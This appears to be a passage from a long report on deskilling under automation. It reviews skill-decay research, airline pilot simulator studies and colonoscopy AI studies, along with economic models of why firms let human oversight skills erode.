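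A loss of 1.27 means that the average person scored below about 90 percent of people fresh from training. In their summary, Arthur and colleagues put the loss after a year at 1.4, which places the average person below 92 percent of newly trained people. They mistakenly describe this as performing at less than 92 percent of the earlier level. Depending on the task, a loss of 1.4 could be a small drop in performance or a very large one.

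People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than on physical ones (1.15 standard deviations versus 0.75). The loss was also larger when the researchers measured accuracy (1.00) than when they measured speed (0.32). An overseer's work is mostly cognitive, and accuracy usually matters more in it than speed. People also lost about twice as much when the second test took place under different conditions from the first. Only four results support that comparison, but it is worrying for anyone who trained in normal operation and has to take over in an emergency.

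Later estimates are lower. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a 2010 meta-analysis of workplace-relevant training, put the average loss at 0.38, compared with 0.95 in the 1998 data. It found no clear link between the loss and how long skills went unused. The largest analysis so far, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

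These rates are probably too high for someone with twenty years in a job. Most of the people Arthur and colleagues covered had only just learned the task, and 88 percent of the results came from laboratories. Continuing to practise a task after learning it slows forgetting, and experienced professionals have had years of such practice. Arthur and colleagues also mostly left out perceptual skills, so their figures may not apply to a radiologist's ability to spot a tumour.

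Automation differs from disuse because experts still get some practice. An airline pilot, for example, still flies every week and is supposed to follow what the autopilot does. Studies of pilots can show whether this is enough to maintain their skills.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

In a 1971 study by Richard Mengelkoch and two colleagues, pilots learned to fly by instruments, stopped flying for four months, and then took a test. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become noticeably worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

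Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same split among pilots who had never stopped flying. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. About three quarters of those hours were in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows the route and guides the autopilot along it. The pilots flew a full flight simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. A second pilot carried out routine requests but offered no other help.

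The pilots could still fly fairly well by hand. While descending towards the airport, they strayed from their assigned course, speed or altitude on 5 of 144 occasions with all the automation on, and on 13 of 144 when flying by hand from the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way. They had more trouble during the busy few minutes when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

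Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had once learned to do but none had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly, and 15 reached it, so they still knew how to use the equipment, but they lost track of the later steps. Four never set the course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error of this kind.

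The researchers also made three instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots:

| Failure | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

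Nearly all the pilots noticed the fault, but many then responded wrongly or late. When the airspeed readings failed, half of them set off the stall warning four or more times before they resolved the problem. They would still have scored almost full marks on a test that measured only whether people notice a fault. The operators at Texas City also had difficulty responding correctly and in time to the pressure spikes they noticed.

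The experiment is weaker evidence that automation caused the errors. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, and the experiment had no comparison group from older aircraft. Failures of this kind might have confused pilots of any generation, and pilots who said they practised for them did no better. The navigation result is more convincing because all the pilots had learned the skill and then stopped using it.

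Casner and colleagues suspected that inattention was the cause, so they asked the pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5 percent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots who follow along while the computer navigates may get practice that daydreaming pilots miss. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8, and the pilots who daydreamed may have been weaker navigators to begin with.

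Other research on hand-flying is less reassuring. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation and performed below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. In simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), how well pilots handled the aircraft depended on how much they had flown recently. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, in which they had to keep two needles on an instrument centred. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

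These results conflict less than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted only errors of more than 10 knots or 300 feet, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from the ideal path. A pilot's flying can become measurably less precise and still stay within those limits on an ordinary day. Logged hours are also a poor measure of practice, because a pilot can log ten hours crossing an ocean on autopilot and make only one landing.

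Airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul and short-haul fleets at random, so age or background may explain part of the gap that Haslbeck and Hoermann found. Still, their study is the best of the group because it is large and the pilots did not volunteer. Regulators take the problem seriously enough to require some recent practice.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

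The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which a doctor finds an adenoma. Signal detection theory would instead use the percentage of patients with adenomas whom the doctor catches, but nobody knows how many the doctor missed. Suppose half of a doctor's patients have adenomas and the doctor finds them in 28 percent of examinations. The doctor is then catching 56 percent of the patients who have any. If only 40 percent of next year's patients have adenomas, an equally skilful doctor will find them in about 22 percent of examinations.

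Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system switched on automatically for some days and off for others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

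The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. In unaided examinations, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4 percent) before they started using AI and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the whole fall was due to the doctors, about one in five patients whose adenomas they would once have found went untreated.

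Marcin Romańczyk, who helped lead the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI was probably part of the cause.

The fall was uneven. I can be traced to particular centres and doctors:

| | Before AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
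| The 5 female doctors | 37.5% | 22.4% |
| The 14 male doctors | 25.2% | 22.4% |

The five women account for about two thirds of the missing detections. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that the best performers are at the greatest risk. She may be right, but Budzyń and colleagues mention another possibility, which is that a centre with an unusually high rate in one period has probably had some luck, and its rate will tend to fall in the next. This can explain why the highest rates fell most, but it does not readily explain why the average of all four centres fell.

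The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found cancers in eight patients, compared with six before. Siddique points out that cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small polyps. But advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial decline in detection.

### Did the doctors lose skill?

The patients may have changed during the study, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before. The detection rate also fell whatever the reason for the examination,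 though the researchers did not know the reason for 37 percent of patients.

Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, still considers differences between the patients a major concern. She adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) that it is unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to an examination without AI. Patient differences could explain the whole fall only if the share of patients with adenomas had dropped by about a fifth among people of similar age and sex. That would be a large change, but clearing a waiting list could have produced some of it.

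A heavier workload may also explain the drop in detection. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The workload grew by less than this, because doctors had also spent time on screening examinations until those stopped in January. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have found less. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking at the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

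Even with the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3 percent, lower than before the AI was introduced. The later patients could have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors could have been busier. The doctors could also have been looking less carefully all the time, with the AI making up for only part of the difference. The study included no centres that had not introduced AI. Those centres also lost the screening programme, so comparing them would have helped to separate these explanations.

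If the doctors did change, AI may look more useful in trials than it is. In the later examinations, AI seems to raise detection by 2.9 percentage points, but detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than the same doctors had achieved before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI in this way.

Forgetting is the least likely explanation. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits. They still did almost half of the later examinations without AI, and the research on disuse gives no reason to expect a loss of this size in people who were doing the task every week.

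It is more plausible that the doctors changed how they looked. In an experiment by Joel Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when an AI system was marking polyps. The gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the marks instead of searching. A doctor used to waiting may keep doing so even when the AI is off. Testing people without the aid therefore measures their skill only if they try as hard as they used to.

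Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call the change "skill reallocation". If the AI reliably spots polyps, doctors may sensibly give less attention to that and more to exposing every fold of the bowel or deciding what to remove. They offer no evidence that the Polish doctors did this, and patients on AI-free days would have been worse off either way. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their work as generating a hypothesis and said good clinical studies must now determine whether the effect is real.

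### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The 5,013 examinations make it more than three times the size of the Polish comparison. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

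| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced doctors, three did better after AI than before it and three did worse. The confidence interval makes a fall of more than about five points unlikely but is consistent with a smaller one. The Polish interval, which runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, also includes falls smaller than five points. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared after adjustment for differences between their patients.

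The two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss may occur while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop. That fits a change of habit better than forgetting.

The difference may also have more mundane explanations. AI did not help the experienced Norwegians, and some doctors found its alerts disturbing, so they may never have relied on it enough to change how they worked. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under five millimetres, which AI is particularly good at finding and which a less attentive doctor would presumably miss first.

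In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and compared matched groups of examinations with and without it. Detection in the unaided examinations did not decline, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved further. An editorial in the journal *Endoscopy* was titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill.

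*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, proposes that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In those data, doctors found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. If distraction is the cause, the harm occurs while the AI is on, and a test of unaided skill would miss it. Alternatively, doctors may have been less inclined to use AI on patients who were already likely to have cancer, and matching may not have removed that difference.

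Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Given the Norwegian trial as well, the evidence for a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is weak. There is stronger evidence for a temporary drop while they are using AI, but it comes from only four centres over one winter.

### What professionals say about themselves

Professionals in other fields also report losing skill, though hardly anyone has tested them. Ehsan and colleagues (2026) studied cancer specialists over a year of using AI and reported "intuition rust", a gradual dulling of expert judgment. When Anthropic studied how its engineers use its model Claude, some worried that they were losing technical skills as they wrote less code themselves, and recognized that they needed those skills to check Claude's work.

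These are people's own accounts, which may overstate or understate the loss of skill. An engineer who feels rusty may only be slower at recalling a command that takes seconds to look up. A doctor who searches less thoroughly than she used to may not know it, because nobody tells her about the polyps she missed. Such reports are most useful for deciding what to test. If the cancer specialists say that they no longer form their own view of a treatment plan before reading the AI's, researchers can ask them to review plans with known faults without the AI, and repeat the test a year later.

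### Which skills go first, and whether they return

In both the pilots' results and the laboratory research, thinking skills decline sooner than manual skills. Someone who has learned a movement thoroughly can go months without practice and still perform it tolerably. People need more frequent practice to remember which step comes next, keep track of the situation and work out an unfamiliar fault. Automation tends to take over this mental work, and a person can stop doing it without anyone noticing, since a pilot who is following the flight looks much like one who isn't.

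Nobody has measured how fast experts lose these skills under automation. The skills of Mengelkoch's pilots had declined after four months without flying, and the 2025 meta-analysis suggests that recently trained people lose half their gains in accuracy in a little over six months. Long experience probably slows this loss. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that none of the studies from aviation or colonoscopy follow the same people closely enough to show how a change in practice affects what they can later detect unaided.

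Whether a skill returns probably depends on why it declined. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks still knows what an adenoma looks like, and the Norwegian results suggest that she will search properly again once the marks are permanently removed. A pilot who has forgotten how to keep track of a route has to relearn it. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, which can make their skills look better preserved than they are. The 2025 meta-analysis warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn. An overseer who has to take over from a failed system has no chance to practice first, so a firm testing what its experts can still do should look at their first attempt.

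## Why might a firm that foresees the loss still let it happen?

A firm that tests its experts without the machine and finds them rusty may have expected the decline and accepted it, because the machine's gains came years before the losses or because someone else bore part of those losses. Researchers set out this reasoning in several models in 2026. They chose their numbers to illustrate a mechanism and did not estimate them from real firms, so the models show that this could happen but don't measure how often it does.

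### Gains now, losses later

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker and a decision-maker who chooses how much the worker uses AI. The worker's output at any moment is

$$\text{output} = (1-u)\,S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u$$

Here S is the worker's skill, measured as what they would produce alone, and u is the intensity of AI use, from 0 (none) to 1 (all the work). The first term is the part the person still does, and the second is what AI use adds. In the second term, α is the gain anyone would get from the tool, and β is how much the gain depends on the user's skill. The γ term makes each further increase in AI use less productive, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

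Skill changes over time according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\left[(1-u)\,\bar{S} - S\right]$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the most skill the worker could reach and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Someone who spends half their time using AI ends up with half of the skill they could have had.

Suppose full skill is 1, α, β and γ are all 1, and κ is 0.3 a year. Output then simplifies to S + u − u². A worker with full skill and no AI produces 1 a year. If the decision-maker discounts the future at about 10 percent a year (a rate of 0.1), producing 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. For a worker who starts with full skill and keeps AI use at u, the total is

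$$10\,(1 + u - u^2) - 7.5\,u$$

The first part is what the output would be worth if skill never fell, and 7.5u is the value lost as skill gradually declines. The total is highest when u is 0.125.

At that level of AI use, output rises at first from 1 to about 1.11. As skill then declines towards 0.875, output falls below its old level after about seven years and settles at about 0.98. The total is still higher with AI, at 10.16 compared with 10 without it, because the gains come early and the losses late. Warning this decision-maker about skill loss would not change the decision, since the calculation already includes it.

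The result depends on how good the tool is. With these numbers, the decision-maker does not adopt AI if α is below 0.75. If α is above 1.25, output settles higher than before, at about 1.05 when α is 1.5, for example. The permanent loss occurs only between these two values, where the tool is good enough to be worth using but not good enough to make up for the skill it erodes.

A decision-maker who cares less about the future uses more AI. Caosun and Aral use a discount rate of 0.33 to represent a manager who expects to stay about three years. The table applies this rate to the same worker and adds a manager who looks only a year ahead. The last column always shows the value of the worker's output at the patient rate of 0.1.

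| Who sets AI use | AI use | Output at first | Output in the long run | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Someone patient | 0.125 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| Manager with a three-year horizon | 0.26 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 9.97 |
| Manager with a one-year horizon | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.85 | 9.48 |

Under either manager, the worker would have been better off if the firm had never adopted AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap, and in this example it occurs when the manager's discount rate exceeds 0.3. The three-year manager does only slight damage and will probably never see it, because output is still about 1.04 when they leave. The next manager takes over a worker whose skill has fallen to 0.84 and is still falling.

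Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but the result does not depend on it. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, the tool helps skilled people more (β is 1.3), and a manager with a three-year horizon still sets AI use nearly twice as high as a worker planning a ten-year career would.

Caosun and Aral measure the worker's welfare by what the worker produces, as if the worker received all of it. A real employee on a fixed salary might get none of the early gain and still take the weaker skill to the next job. If the firm's owners are as patient as the worker and the output belongs to them, they also lose the same 0.03 because of the three-year manager.

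Even a patient firm can choose more AI than is good for the worker, because it does not count the value of her skill outside the job. A software engineer in a city with many employers can take her skill elsewhere, and she may use it for projects of her own. In the example, the patient firm's choice leaves the worker worse off if full skill is worth more than about 0.17 a year to her outside the job, in addition to the 1 it produces on the job.

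When the tool's benefit depends little on skill, workers' skill levels can diverge permanently. In one example with a β of 0.3, people who start below about a third of their potential use AI heavily and lose skill, which makes AI still more attractive to them, until they have no skill left. People who start above that threshold use AI little and reach their full potential. A more impatient manager raises the threshold, so a small difference in how far ahead the manager looks can determine whether a worker becomes an expert.

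### A better checker and a weaker reserve

In Caosun and Aral's model, skill matters because it adds to everyday output. Nothing ever fails in the model, so it leaves out the harm that an overseer is there to prevent. Gan and Gan address that harm by modelling an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. They ask how large a skill reserve the organisation will keep, meaning the unaided ability it still has when the checker is down.

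People and checker supply separate evidence, which adds up when each contribution is measured as a squared d′:

$$d'^2 = \text{baseline} + K + \text{checker}$$

The baseline is what people without special training would notice, and K is the ability that training and practice add. The checker contributes nothing when it is down.

Suppose training would raise K from 2 to 3, the baseline is 0.25, and staff wrongly flag 5 percent of correct items. The formula gives these detection rates:

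| Checker | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 56% |
| Weak (adds 2.25) | 68% | 76% |
| Strong (adds 16) | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The same training helps people catch 12 more errors in 100 when there is no checker, seven or eight more with the weak checker, and about one more in 800 with the strong one. An organisation that buys the strong checker therefore has much less reason to pay for training. The training would still be valuable during an outage, but outages are uncommon.

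Gan and Gan simulated organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each loses 15 percent of its trained ability per period unless practice or training replaces it. Practice is costly because people do by hand what the machine would do faster. The checker is down 20 percent of the time, and an outage lasts about eight periods on average. Each organisation bears all the harm from missed errors and minimises its total cost. The table starts from a long stretch in which the checker has worked:

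| Checker | Routine practice kept | Detection with checker working | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation gives up routine practice entirely and keeps only a little training. When that checker fails, the organisation's staff detect 21.5 percent of errors, not much better than the 12.6 percent that people without the training would detect. They rebuild their skill quickly, and after ten periods they are only six points behind the organisation with the weakest checker. Whether that is soon enough depends on how long a period lasts, which the simulation doesn't specify, and on what goes wrong in the meantime.

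It can also be rational for a firm to wait for a failure before rebuilding skill. When outages tend to last, one that has begun will probably continue, which makes skill more valuable. With the intermediate checker, the first unit of trained ability is worth 4.38 during an outage and 1.98 while the checker works. The firm therefore invests more after the failure than before, but that training cannot help with errors it has already let through.

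### Lowest expected cost and a minimum standard

The organisation with the best checker has made no mistake by its own measure. While the checker works, it misses 0.7 percent of errors. During outages it misses 41.3 percent on average, once staff have had some time to rebuild. Since the checker works 80 percent of the time, the overall miss rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.7\% + 0.2 \times 41.3\% \approx 8.8\%$$

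The organisation with the weakest checker misses only 23.0 percent during outages but 15.0 percent overall. A firm that wants to minimise its expected cost should buy the best checker and let its staff's skill decline.

Suppose a regulator requires staff to detect at least half of errors whenever the checker is down. The organisation with the best checker would breach this standard at the start of every long outage. The standard applies in full during every outage, whereas an expected-cost calculation gives rarer outages less weight. A hospital that loses its checking software for a week needs staff who can detect errors that week, even if its average for the year is good.

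Meeting the standard would raise the expected cost for the organisation with the best checker by about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. That is still well below the 1.203 for the organisation that starts from the same level of skill but has the intermediate checker, and which meets the standard without being told to. A firm could therefore have both the better checker and the reserve at a lower expected cost than with the intermediate checker, but it has no reason to maintain the reserve unless someone requires it.

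Staff could also flag more items during an outage. If the organisation with the best checker let its false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 percent, detection at the start of an outage would rise from 21.5 to 50.6 percent without any extra skill. But in a batch of 1,000 correct items, staff would wrongly flag 200 instead of 50. For a short outage, accepting more false alarms may be a cheaper way to meet the standard than years of training.

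With a minimum standard, nobody needs to estimate how often the checker will fail, which a firm can seldom learn from its own records. The standard also offers some protection if errors are more common during outages. The simulation assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, but a software update could introduce errors and disable the checker at the same time. If errors were three times as common during outages and the organisations had planned for equal rates, the one with the best checker would lose its advantage, missing about 18 percent of errors overall compared with about 17 percent for the one with the weakest.

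All these organisations bear the full harm from their errors. If an organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30 percent of the harm, it keeps trained ability of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker first fails, that organisation detects 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent. Customers or patients bear the rest of the harm, as they did with the firm that dropped its review because it bore only half. An organisation that bears less than about 3 percent never invests in skill, even during an outage.

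Making firms liable for the harm they cause would correct this second problem. But the organisation with the best checker would still not meet the standard, because it already pays for every error and finds the small reserve cheapest anyway. A legislator who wants people to be able to take over would have to require that ability directly.

### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

A firm can also choose whose skill to maintain. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this choice over two periods. It separates progress in AI into capability, which is how much of the work the system gets right when it functions, and reliability, which is how often it functions. When the system doesn't function, the worker does the task alone.

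The firm decides how involved to keep each worker in work that the AI could do. The model is mainly about workers who are less productive than the AI, so involving them lowers output today but leaves them more skilled later. They learn from the system when it works and get practice when it fails, whereas workers who mostly watch lose skill.

A more reliable system makes skill harder to maintain, because workers practise the skill when the system fails. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of the paper's examples, a worker needs about 57 percent involvement to keep their skill if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and about 92 percent if it fails only 5 percent of the time. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony, since failures are also the reason for keeping the skill.

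When workers cannot change jobs, the firm values them only as a fallback. It sets a target for the skill it needs from them in the second period and involves each worker just enough to reach it. In the paper's example, the AI gets half of the task load right when it functions, and the target is for a worker to handle about 25 percent of the load alone. The firm fully involves workers who can do less than about 22 percent, partly involves those between 22 and 29 percent, and lets the skill of workers above 29 percent decline.

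The firm favours the least skilled workers because they have the most to learn, and because wages in the model rise faster at higher levels of skill, so it is cheaper to improve skill at the bottom. A firm like this would have many barely adequate substitutes for the AI and few experts. The firm invests less if the AI will be more reliable in the second period, but a more capable AI doesn't change how much it invests, because skill helps the firm only when the AI is down.

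This differs from Gan and Gan's result, in which a better checker leads the organisation to keep less skill even if the checker fails just as often. In their model, staff add something while the checker works, so a better checker reduces the need for them. In the model by Singh and colleagues, the less productive workers add nothing while the AI works. A firm would need to know which model describes its own staff before it could predict how an upgrade would affect its reserve.

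The pattern can reverse when workers are free to move. Singh and colleagues add a second, identical firm and assume that both pay the same standard wage for a given level of skill, so the firms compete through what workers learn on the job. Involving a worker who is almost as productive as the AI reduces output only slightly, and extra skill is worth more to that worker because wages rise steeply near the top. Among workers below the AI's level, firms may therefore give the most practice to the strongest and the least to the weakest. The results are similar in an extended version where firms can also offer bonuses.

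Competition for workers also changes the effect of AI progress. Under competition, a more capable system leads firms to involve people more, because there is more to learn from it. Greater reliability can raise or lower involvement. In one example, involvement is highest when the AI fails about half the time, because workers in the model learn best from a mixture of success and failure. This peak weakens or disappears if they learn only from watching the system succeed, or only from stepping in when it fails.

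A firm whose workers can leave may invest less in practice than one whose workers cannot. This happens when workers give little weight to what a job will teach them, because offering practice then attracts few recruits and the firm still loses some of the people it has trained. The economist Gary Becker made the classic version of this argument in 1962, explaining why firms should not be expected to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere.

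Two identical firms can split into one that trains its workers and one that does not. In an example by Singh and colleagues, the firm that trains earns 7.47 per worker, while its rival, which hires from the same pool and trains nobody, earns 7.73. Each firm would prefer the other to do the training. The question of who pays for training also arises with beginners, who still have most of their skill to acquire.

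### Why it is hard to go back

A firm might let skill decline because it believes it can return to the old way of working if the automated system performs poorly. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models why this may fail by simulating a population of people who tend to copy more successful peers. Those who work without AI earn an amount equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, while those who use AI earn a fixed amount regardless of skill but gradually lose their skill.

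In the simplest version of the model, expert work is worth 1, and a population of experts takes up AI only if using it is worth more than that. Once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, the value of using AI has to fall below about 0.32 before people go back. At a value of 0.6, neither group switches, even though experts produce two thirds more than AI users.

People stay with AI because the first person to give it up does badly. That person starts with almost no skill and earns very little, so nobody wants to copy them, and they may switch back before relearning much. Working without AI spreads only if people who give it up earn more on average, over the time they hold out, than AI users do. That depends on how fast people relearn, not how fast they forgot. If they relearn twice as fast, the return begins at about 0.49 instead of 0.32.

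The gap narrows if people sometimes choose at random between the two ways of working. When they do this 2 percent of the time, adoption begins at about 0.82 and the return at about 0.48. A firm that occasionally has staff work without AI would be doing something similar.

A temporary advantage can lock people into relying on AI. Lambiotte raised the value of AI from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, a 15-week boost had no lasting effect, but after a 17-week boost every simulated population kept relying on AI. These durations depend on the assumption that skills change substantially within about five weeks, which is much faster than experienced professionals appear to forget. When forgetting was four times slower, the boost had to last about 37 weeks.

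The people in Lambiotte's model copy what is rewarded now and do not look ahead, so the model describes how a profession could drift into dependence better than how one firm would plan. A firm that plans could still become dependent. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who stops using AI regains half of any lost skill in about 2.3 years. The patient firm in the example has lost only an eighth of its worker's skill and could return to working without AI fairly easily. A firm that had automated everything would start from zero, and for more than two years its workers would produce less than half of what they once did, so it would probably pay more if its AI supplier raised prices.

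### Testing the assumptions

All these models assume that relying on AI takes away practice. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* with a different model, in which people choose how much effort to make and effort builds skill. More help from AI raises output at a given level of skill, but it also lets people make less effort, so over time there may be fewer skilled people and lower output overall. The paper also finds that improving the AI's output can lower productivity if the system still fails as often, because people who expect good help have done less of the work themselves when it doesn't arrive.

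The agreement among several models is weaker support than it seems, because Aouad and colleagues also assume that skill comes from effort that AI discourages. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their results do not apply to tools that teach. A radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the AI's result can use AI heavily and still practise on every case, and the result may even give her feedback she would not otherwise get.

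Caosun and Aral's model also assumes that a person who hands over all the work eventually has no skill left. The results from the Boeing 747 pilots and the Norwegian endoscopists suggest that experienced people who still do some of the work keep much more skill than the model implies. If skill levels off well above zero, a patient firm can use more AI than is optimal in the model and lose less by doing so.

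The same pilots show the problem with treating skill as one number. An average of their hand-flying and their much weaker navigation would have looked acceptable, but good hand-flying does little to help a pilot who cannot navigate. A single number also leaves out new skills. A programmer who writes less code may get worse at writing it but better at designing systems or finding faults in an AI system's output. Gan and Gan treat each kind of error as a separate task with its own required level of skill, which is sensible but gives a firm much more to measure.

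Singh and colleagues also assume that workers lose skill in proportion to how far below the AI they are, and that those at or above its level lose none, however little they practise. This matters for oversight because it means that, in the model, the people best able to catch an AI system's mistakes always keep their skill. Nothing in the research on forgetting supports this assumption, so the model is a poor guide to what happens to a firm's leading experts.

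Failures in these models are also easy to recognise. In Gan and Gan's model, staff know at once that the checker is down and begin to rebuild, and in the model by Singh and colleagues, a worker knows when to take over. But real failures can go unnoticed, as the sepsis predictor's did. If nobody noticed that the best checker in the simulation had failed, no rebuilding would begin, and detection would stay near 21.5 percent for as long as the failure lasted. It would probably be lower if staff went on trusting the checker. An unnoticed failure therefore makes a small reserve more dangerous than the simulation suggests, though a larger reserve would help only if people used it.

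Finally, most of the calculations hold the machine's abilities fixed, while real systems are improving quickly. In the worked example, output falls below its old level only after about seven years. If α rises to 1.25 before then, output never falls below that level, and the firm loses nothing by having let some skill go. If α reaches 2.75, the AI does all the work in the model. The worker's skill falls to zero, but output is still 75 percent higher than before.

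The comparison is less simple for an overseer, because a checker that detects more errors while it works may break down just as often as the old one. Gan and Gan found that this kind of improvement weakens the reserve without removing the need for it. Other protections during a failure reduce that need, such as a second, independent checker or the ability to stop the service until the checker is back. A payroll office that can delay a batch of payments by two days may need no reserve at all. An intensive care unit can't pause its patients' care, so it has to know before a failure what its staff can still do.

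## How can newcomers become experts if machines do the beginner's work?

Most of the people who oversee automated systems today learned their work before machines could do it. Their successors may never acquire the same skill, either because a machine does the tasks that would have taught them or because no firm hires them as beginners. This never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because there is no earlier, better performance to compare with. A newcomer who has always worked with AI may look competent until someone tests them without it, alongside people who trained without it.

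### Learning with an AI assistant

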